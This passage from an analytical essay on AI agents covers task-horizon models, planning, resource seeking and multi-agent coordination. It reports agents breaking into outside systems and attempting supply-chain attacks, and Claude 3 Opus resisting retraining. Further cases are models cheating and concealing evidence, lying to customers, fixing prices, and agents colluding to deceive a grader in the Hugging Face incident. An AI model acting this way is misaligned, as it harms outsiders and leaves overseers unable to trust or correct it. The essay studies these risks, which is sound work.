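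Ord found that this curve fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. From that, the curve would predict a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

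The half-life model has held up less well since. It predicts that 80% horizons should be about a third of 50% horizons, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, already put them at roughly a fifth. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's old tasks, for which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

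In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the chance of failure change during the task. In the same notation,

$$S(t)=0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord responded to this result by withdrawing the assumption of a constant rate and taking 0.6 as typical of AI agents.

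The table compares both versions with measurements on METR's old tasks. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's evaluation, as relayed by a LessWrong user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if k = 1 | 80% horizon if k = 0.6 | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 9 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 21 min | 25 min |
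| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |

Neither version works for all three. Opus 4.5 would need a k of about 0.48 to match its measured value, but its estimated k is similar to that of other AI agents. Ord was puzzled by this and suspected noise, since there is little data for any one model.

A low k doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord pointed out in his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the failure rate seem to fall over time, even if it were constant within each task. METR reports that on tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its success depends a lot on which task it gets.

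For very long plans, the choice of k matters a lot. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would complete a plan requiring 40 hours of connected work 0.4% of the time if k = 1, and 9% of the time if k = 0.6. The higher rate might be enough for somebody running many copies. The data aren't enough to determine which value is more accurate. Hamilton found that his formula and METR's curve fitted about equally well, yet Ord calculates that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20.

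### Success on real research tasks

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, both of which actual work often lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of the time at launching it.

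The writer Ramez Naam was gloomier about such figures. In September, he read OpenAI's earlier data as showing that the 80% horizon had stayed near 15 minutes during 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses the newer data to estimate it at about 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for similar tasks at Google. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Those forecasts would put the horizon 33 times higher.

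Naam's short horizon and OpenAI's rising success rates are compatible. If we treat the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long and fit Hamilton's curve to OpenAI's figures, the 80% horizon is about three minutes in March and ten minutes in October. Each fit uses only two points, but the results suggest that the 80% horizon can be short and still have grown over the year.

Part of the gap to METR's figures arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, which alone could reduce a factor of 33 to about three. The rest probably reflects how messy real work is. Whatever the cause, an orchestrator that can't be relied on for half an hour of ordinary research would be poorly suited to carrying out a secret plan lasting years, unless it could try many times without anyone noticing its failures.

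### Making a plan and carrying it out

A model can fail at a long task because it planned badly or because it made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these causes by giving models the plan. Each model received a list of common words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

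Nearly all the models got the first sum right. But when they had to answer without reasoning in writing first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts, despite already having the steps to follow.

Small improvements per step matter a great deal here. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

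$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps if its accuracy per step is 99%, and 693 steps if its accuracy is 99.9%. That gain would hardly show up in a test of single questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times longer with the same chance of success.

In practice, accuracy fell as the work went on. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns and found that the more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made. This also happened with larger models. It resembles the goal drift in the simulated investment fund, where models seemed to copy the pattern of their earlier replies. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers suggest that such training directs a model towards success rather than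 continuing the text, although removing the models' earlier reasoning from the context window may also have helped.

Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one turn, with reasoning allowed, and still be right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and GPT-5 2,176. These models date from 2025, and the task gave them no opportunity to choose between plans or repair a mistake. Still, the experiment shows why we shouldn't infer from a short time horizon that a model can't plan far ahead, since it could have an excellent plan for the next year and lose track of it soon after starting.

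There is also some direct evidence that models form plans. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line, the model had already activated possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" to go with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It had chosen the final word in advance and was selecting the earlier words to lead up to it. The plan covered less than a dozen words, but the model formed it without being asked to plan.

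The evidence for planning over longer stretches comes from behaviour. Debugging tasks require a model to revise its plan after each repair, so success on the longer ones suggests that models can do this. In the investment experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of its original goal while it pursued a temporary one. GPT-5.6 Sol took steps whose benefit came later, some of them forbidden. METR saw it hide code in intermediate submissions to reveal something about a task's hidden tests, which is useful only for a later submission. Researchers have also tried simulated businesses that run for months, though these test the handling of money as much as planning.

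Each of these plans ends with the poem, the program or the final score. They show that models plan, and that better models can adjust a plan over many steps, as Drexler would have expected of a good service.

### How far away an outcome can be and still count

There is less evidence about whether models give weight to outcomes after the task. Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted utility functions to models' choices, also asked GPT-4o to choose between sums of money now and larger sums later. Its answers followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do: the value it placed on money fell quickly over short delays and more slowly over longer ones. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-4o gives some weight to events years away. But the money was imaginary, and Zhou and Ackerman's essay competition showed that such stated preferences can have little effect on how much effort a model makes elsewhere.

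Claude 3 Opus's attempts to protect its values from retraining are stronger evidence of planning beyond the current task, because the benefit lay in later runs. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. That could reflect concern about what people would do to the model afterwards. It could equally be an attempt to get the current work accepted, in which case the model was planning no further ahead than the end of the task.

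One could measure the horizon more directly by varying the delay. An orchestrator with a fixed token budget for a market study could use some of its tokens to write detailed notes that won't improve this study but would improve the next one. Its instructions don't ask it to prepare for later studies. The tester tells it that the next study will take place tomorrow, in a month, in five years or never, and records how many tokens it uses on notes each time. A model whose choices don't depend on later outcomes should use none. One that writes the same notes even when there will be no next study is probably writing them out of habit. If the number of tokens falls as the delay grows, the tester can estimate roughly how far ahead the model plans.

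A tester could repeat the test with a standing instruction to keep improving the studies, to see how much of the planning horizon comes from the deployment. The tester would have to make both versions look like ordinary work, because METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

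## Does it seek resources and access beyond what the task needs?

An orchestrator that uses part of its budget to write notes for later studies is saving for the future on a small scale. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would do this on a large scale, almost whatever their goals were. In his example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also have a reason to get more computing power, and money to pay for it. Omohundro expected such drives in any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

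The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals help achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom listed preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. The argument doesn't assume that the agent enjoys power. An orchestrator that wanted its cargo-bike studies to be as influential as possible, for as long as possible, would have a use for all of these.

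Drexler accepts the thesis but thinks people apply it too widely, because Bostrom limited it to agents whose final goals concern the future. Bostrom also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Drexler argues that, if so, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence, and making it more intelligent won't extend that goal. He writes that optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", and securing next year's electricity, for example, would only slow the translation down.

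A system with a narrow goal can still have reason to gather resources. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery would serve it. Drexler therefore adds that the objective should have limits in space, time and scope, and that the system's score should fall when it uses resources or has unintended effects that matter to people. He considers these natural conditions for AI services.

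### The same study with and without a spending cap

Suppose the orchestrator can buy sales data for the cargo-bike study. Each purchase makes a correct recommendation more likely, though by less each time. If the orchestrator weighs the benefit against the cost, it chooses the amount x that maximizes

$$V\left(1-e^{-x/k}\right)-c\,x$$

V is the value of a correct recommendation, and the term in brackets is the chance of getting one. A smaller k means the data help sooner. c is the orchestrator's penalty for each euro spent. The best amount to spend is k × ln(V / ck). If V is €1,000, k is €20 and c is 1, the best amount is about €78, which gives a 98% chance of a correct recommendation.

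If c is 0, there is no best amount to spend. Spending €200 would raise the chance to 99.995%, and the next euro would still help a little. Bostrom made a similar objection to bounded goals. An AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so it might go on building equipment to check.

A cap of €50 solves this problem even if c is 0. The orchestrator spends the €50, accepts a chance of about 92% and writes the study. But the cap limits only what the orchestrator buys. If it finds a colleague's password for an expensive market database in a shared folder, it can use the password without spending anything, so for this kind of access it is in the same position as when c is 0. Drexler's condition about unintended effects would cover using the password, but only if the developer penalizes the system for such effects.

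The orchestrator's reason to accumulate resources also depends on when its task ends. Once the study is finished, unspent money is useless to it. If its job is instead to run the bike shop for a year, it can invest unspent money in stock. At a return of 10% a month, a euro held on the first day grows to about €3.14 by the end of the year, while a euro that arrives on the last day stays a euro. The reason to accumulate therefore weakens as the end approaches, but it doesn't weaken if the task has no end date.

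Resources can also accumulate when no system reasons this way, through the tropisms that Drexler described. He goes through Bostrom's list and finds that the economy already tends toward every item on it. For example, companies compete to build better hardware, and people keep software that is useful, though each task behind this growth has an end. In 2023 he applied the point to language models. Developers try to make the models smaller and more efficient, but better models attract more use, so the number of running copies and their total consumption go up. An orchestrator can be part of this growth while using less than its budget on every task. Retraining it to seek fewer resources wouldn't stop the growth, which comes from customer demand.

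### An agent told to make money

The money-maximizing agent that Drexler singled out has no such limits. In February 2025 the start-up Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a test based on a mild version of this case, partly because acquiring capital is a step in many scenarios of dangerous AI. A language model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. It finds suppliers by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

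Vending-Bench 2 followed in November 2025. It runs for one simulated year and adds late deliveries, customers who demand refunds, and suppliers that overcharge or go out of business. The score is the final bank balance. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

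| Test | Who ran the business | Started with | Ended with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, average of five runs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $500 | $2,218 |
| Vending-Bench, average of five runs | o3-mini | $500 | $907 |
| Vending-Bench, one attempt | A person | $500 | $844 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Gemini 3 Pro | $500 | $5,478 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $500 | $8,018 |
| Project Vend, first month | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About $1,000 | Under $800 |

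The early models were erratic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, but in one run it misread its delivery schedule, decided that the business had failed, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Breakdowns like this didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so lack of memory doesn't explain them well. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was much steadier, although Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year.

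Opus 4.6 was also more ruthless. It told a customer that a refund was coming and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers about what their competitors were charging. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded the others to fix prices. Nobody had suggested cheating customers, though its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, and Andon Labs saw signs that it knew the business was simulated.

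The model's task in these tests was to make money, so a large balance doesn't show that it wanted more than the task needed. Its lies about refunds are more informative. They are what we would expect under Drexler's conditions, because the score counted dollars and ignored harm to customers. The goal covered only one year, but that limit didn't make lying any less attractive.

In the real shop, Claude often gave up money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes below cost, and let customers talk it into discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, though they were almost all of its customers. In a second phase, described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. Another Claude instance acted as chief executive and cut discounts by about 80%, but it still approved requests for lenient treatment about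 eight times as often as it refused them.

Anthropic suspected that much of this came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend trying to be nice. If so, a trained disposition was competing with the assigned goal, as in the tests of half-hearted effort. A model with a strong drive of its own to accumulate money would have bargained harder. But the later result on Vending-Bench 2 suggests that we shouldn't rely on this softness. It may disappear as developers train models to get better results, or when models are told more forcefully to make a profit.

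### Overreach in security tests

The clearest evidence of systems taking more access than anyone gave them comes from security tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, often has AI agents try to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one such exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.

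In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) and one of Sol's 35 (about 3%). Most of the 17 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they weren't independent. The figures are therefore too uncertain to show how much more often Mythos 5 would overreach in another setting.

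The agents had been authorised to attack only the simulated network. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs the prompt also contained a mistake that made the task look impossible within its limits. These flaws don't fully explain the agents' conduct, because AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

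AISI then built a fully simulated version, so that an attack on outsiders couldn't hurt anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release and again without the filters, completed an attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI reworded the instructions to restrict the agents to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

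Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A company that runs an orchestrator overnight could easily create the same situation by setting up a generic reply to the orchestrator's questions.

The three percentages count only completed attacks, so they measure skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.5's zero may partly reflect its weaker abilities. However, AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the other two models.

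The models came out in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of them, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, a Russian news report, adds that OpenAI modelled this test on the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of overreach without becoming more restrained in general. The two tests also set different tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

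According to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed later in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations during its own security evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a testing environment run by another company connected to the open internet. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

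Cheating within tests is more common than these serious cases. AISI counts an agent as cheating when it takes an out-of-scope or forbidden action to achieve the task's goal. Every model it had tested on its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Models often failed to admit cheating when questioned afterwards.

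Such problems appear much less common in ordinary work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for in coding tasks, but the rates remained low. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and recorded about half as many serious problems as with Sol. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the work in these tests is much closer to a market study than AISI's challenges are.

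OpenAI did not always consider a low rate good enough. In late September it held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of what the company wanted on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

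### Copying itself and mining cryptocurrency

The most far-reaching access would be to a computer outside the developer's control on which the model could run a copy of itself. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, 86 tasks that test the abilities a model would need for this. The tasks cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, installing the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. AISI tests these steps separately, so no model escapes.

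Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models in the first round. AISI sorted the tasks into 20 groups and counted a model as passing a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate was above 50% in 15 of the groups, and in nine when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. It could rent computers from a cloud provider in a test setting, but the models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that kept running. AISI concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication.

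The abilities have improved quickly. In December 2025 AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI had seen capabilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the models had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The incidents of July 2026 made this second finding out of date. In the self-replication tests, however, AISI tells the model to obtain the money or the computer, so a high score shows that the model can do so when asked, but not whether it would ever try unasked.

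One reported case comes closer to that. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba was training a coding agent called ROME by reinforcement learning when a firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. The team's technical report, published around the end of 2025, says the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks mentioned neither. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but when they compared the times of the alarms with their training records, they found that the agent itself had started the activity.

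This is an unusually direct example of a system taking a resource its task didn't need, since mining coins doesn't help anyone fix a program. The researchers called the mining a side effect of using tools freely during training. They gave few details and didn't show that the agent meant to keep or spend the coins. An agent that tries out many commands during training may start to mine without having any use for the coins. Without a test of what it would have done with them, we can't tell whether it had a goal.

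### Why the systems went too far

There are three plausible reasons why a system might take more than its task requires:

- It is trying to complete the assigned task and reaches for whatever helps.
- It has misunderstood its limits, or somebody set them badly.
- It is accumulating money, access or computing power for later use.

Omohundro and Bostrom had the third in mind when they wrote about agents with long-lasting goals. We could distinguish it from the first by what the orchestrator does after finishing the task. If it used a colleague's password for the cargo-bike study, it doesn't need the password once the study is done. If it then saves the password in an obscure file, or keeps collecting passwords unrelated to the study, the assigned task no longer explains its behaviour.

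| Case | Did it help with the assigned task? | Were the limits unclear? | Was anything kept for later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs in July 2026 | Yes | In part | Accounts, for other agents on the same challenge |
| AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Less so after AISI rewrote the instructions | Nothing known |
| Claude models and three organisations | Probably | Yes | Nothing known |
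| False promises in Vending-Bench 2 | Yes | Yes | Money, which was the assigned goal |
| Mining by Alibaba's agent | No | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of the evidence supports the first explanation. AISI concludes that its agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been set, and that deception was a by-product. OpenAI says Sol's two actions were attempts to find a way into the simulated network. The tasks all had an end, so these agents had bounded goals in one of Drexler's senses. They still overreached, much as one would expect from Minsky's remark. They seem to have given more weight to solving the challenge than to not bothering a stranger on the internet.

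Badly set limits also contributed. The Claude models might not have reached the three organisations if the test environment had been sealed off, as it should have been. An agent that has been told it is in an exercise may reasonably assume that every computer it can reach is part of it. But Astra carried out attacks even after AISI had rewritten the instructions, so clearer wording doesn't fully solve the problem. An employee who attacked an outside company after reading the same instructions couldn't plausibly claim to have misunderstood them.

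There is little evidence that agents accumulate resources or access. Apart from the mining, the closest example is an agent in AISI's July runs that left public messages telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts, so the first agent had in effect created a memory store that AISI hadn't provided, and its access carried over from one run to another. All of this still served the challenge. An agent with its own goals would have had a reason to keep the accounts secret and use them for something else.

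There is also some evidence against hidden aims. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. A model that wanted more freedom for later versions of itself would have a motive to sabotage that research. The study found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two of the Claude models often openly refused to take part in the research. The tested models were older than Mythos 5 and Astra, so the result may not hold for the newest systems.

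An agent can do serious damage for the sake of a bounded task, and the malicious code the maintainer received was dangerous whether or not the agent had long-term plans. But the remedy depends on why the agent oversteps. If it seeks only what helps with the task, its owner can block the forbidden routes, make the permitted route workable and stop the run at a set time. The danger then largely ends with the run, apart from whatever the run has left behind. A system that accumulated resources or access for later use would try to plan around each of these measures.

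The test settings make it hard to say how often any of this would happen in an ordinary deployment. AISI disables the filters to measure the most a model can do, so its rates will tend to be higher than those of the public product. But switching off a separate filter doesn't give a model a new inclination; it only reveals actions the filter would have stopped. The finding that Mythos 5 and Astra sometimes attack outsiders is therefore evidence about the models themselves, although the 21% and 29.2% rates mainly reflect the conditions of those exercises.

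The tasks are also unusual, because an agent in a security test is told to break into computers and has to work out which break-ins are allowed. An orchestrator writing a market study has no such instruction, and most of the sources it needs are public or for sale. The pressure to overreach would come from a missing sales figure or an expensive database, and would usually be weaker. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push agents to break rules, so an owner who demands a figure that doesn't exist may come closest to reproducing AISI's results by accident.

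AISI also can't yet say when its agents in July understood that they were dealing with real people, and calls the evidence mixed. An agent may behave worse than it would in the real world if it thinks everyone it meets is fictional, or better if it suspects a test and expects someone to be checking. AISI names this as the main limitation of its results on Astra.

This problem is getting worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its conduct, but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. If later models overreach less often in such tests, it will be harder to tell whether they have become more restrained or only better at recognising tests.

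## Are an orchestrator and its helpers one agent or many?

In the British security tests, the agent that left its accounts for others was helping runs it would never interact with and that had little in common with it except their assignment. Drexler's safeguards work best when separate systems don't help each other like this. If an orchestrator and its helpers are in effect one agent, a user who has one helper check another's work is having that agent check its own work.

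### Adding up what several agents want

Drexler was answering writers who assumed that a group of very capable systems would act as a single agent. One of his replies is that there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one. A utility function ranks outcomes and gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but its scale is arbitrary. Suppose the helper for Germany assigns 1 to recommending manufacturer A and 0 to recommending manufacturer B, while the helper for France assigns 0 to A and 2 to B. If we add the numbers, B wins by 2 to 1. If we first divide the French helper's numbers by four, its choices stay the same, but A wins by 1 to 0.5.

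The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's choices are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and it never overrules a preference that all its members share, it must act as if it maximized a weighted sum:

$$W = w_G U_G + w_F U_F$$

The members' own choices don't determine the weights w, so something else must. In the market study, the lead model sets them by deciding whose findings go into the recommendation.

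Drexler adds that when rational agents interact, they can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Suppose the two helpers share a search budget, and each cares only about its own chapter. If both take a modest share, each chapter is worth 3. If one takes most of the budget, its chapter is worth 4 and the other's is worth 0. If both try to take most of it, each chapter is worth 1. Each helper does better by taking more, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. A single agent that cared about the whole study and decided for both helpers would have chosen 3 and 3.

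Both examples require the helpers to have different goals. If the goal of each is to make the whole study good, they have the same utility function, and how their utilities are weighted no longer matters. Helpers with identical neural network weights can still have different goals. For example, two copies told to make their own chapters as long as possible will compete for space. So the argument shows that a group of agents need not be one agent, but any particular group might still be.

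The objection Drexler considers more fundamental is that a client who deals with several systems can talk to one of them or to its competitor. Anyone who treats them as a single entity assumes a restriction on communication that doesn't exist.

Many orchestrated products present a single entity to the user. The user of the market study types into one box and gets one answer. They can't ask the French helper why it left out a sales figure, and that helper has stopped running by the time the study arrives. The developer could change this by saving each helper's findings and letting the user ask about them. On Drexler's structural test, the same system can therefore be one entity to its user and several to its developer.

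### Three designs

Drexler argued that people can easily prevent capable systems from colluding. It helps if the systems differ, share no history, and have limited communication with each other, and if some act as independent critics. Current designs meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | One model calling fixed tools | One model directing copies of itself | Different models checking each other |
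|---|---|---|---|
| Different components | Yes, but only the model plans | No | Yes |
| Independent critics | None | Weak | Stronger, if the models really differ |
| Limited communication | Yes, tools only return results | Only if the harness enforces it | Only if the harness enforces it |
| No shared history | Only one history exists | Separate context windows, same training | Separate training, on overlapping data |

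Drexler points out that a fixed function can't negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose, so a model can't collude with a fixed tool such as a search engine. But a search engine also can't evaluate the model's plan and reject it, so a model with fixed tools is the design closest to a single agent.

Copies can object, though they will tend to overlook the same things. If the writer and the critic each miss an error with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

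$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the writer and the critic each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% get past both. A critic that always misses what the writer misses adds nothing.

Using different models should lower the correlation, though probably by less than one might expect from the number of providers, since models from ten providers had similar preferences about which questions to answer. How the models exchange views also matters. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research showing that when models debate, pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. Critics would be less exposed to this pressure if they wrote down their objections before reading each other's.

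The same paper cites a finding that a single agent with the same tools and retrieved text often does as well as several agents, or better, at much lower cost. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to give up the separation that Drexler wanted.

### The same mind in several places

The argument for treating an orchestrator and its copies as one agent is that a single model plans the work, receives the results in its context window, and decides when the work is finished. A human manager does all this too, but the copies share the lead model's ambitions and habits, whereas a manager's staff have their own.

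Copies that share weights can also cooperate without exchanging messages. In the dispute over the search budget, two copies that reason in the same way will probably make the same choice, so the only realistic outcomes are 3 each or 1 each. A copy that realises this has a reason to choose 1. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in the 1980s. It is less dependable for language models, because their answers vary from run to run and each copy is given different text.

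The main argument for counting them as many agents is that they work from different text. A helper has only its brief and what it finds itself, and the lead sees only what the helper sends back. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes a "coordination tax", in which agents working in parallel can explore more but have to compress their information into messages. Whether the added exploration outweighs this drawback depends on the task. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, performance rises with team size and reaches 89% with five agents. Coordination overhead and errors that spread between agents matter more on tasks that require a long interaction with an environment. A market study with dozens of linked searches is closer to these longer tasks.

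Mert Cemri and colleagues examined such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven popular frameworks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. They concluded that better models alone wouldn't solve all of these problems, because even an organisation of very capable people can fail badly if its structure is wrong.

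Some of these failures would also happen to an agent working alone, so not all of them are evidence that the system consists of many agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same 14 categories to its own agents and classifies 32.3% of their failures as misalignment between agents. The largest part of that, 13.2 percentage points, came from agents acting against their own reasoning. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9 points and withholding information for 0.8.

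Other failures occur because the helpers are too similar. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that earlier researchers attributed the limits of adding agents to redundant outputs, limited diversity and rising coordination overhead. We would expect copies of one model to produce redundant outputs with little diversity. Helpers can be too alike to contribute anything new and still know too little about each other's work to act as one agent.

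In the market study, the lead and its copies share an assigned goal and a set of trained dispositions, but each has an incomplete view of the work. Poor communication makes them worse at carrying out a complicated plan, but it won't stop them from all favouring the same manufacturer.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

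METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of their behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of runs. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

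The trouble began with tasks that couldn't be solved. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for a way to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store and began to leave messages there. Late on July 8, an agent posted the first message on what became the main board, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the board had received more than 70,000 messages and files.

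Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would inspect their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected.

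The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often delegated parts of them to other agents. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for shared files, including an "owner" for each file and messages such as HOLD and VETO.

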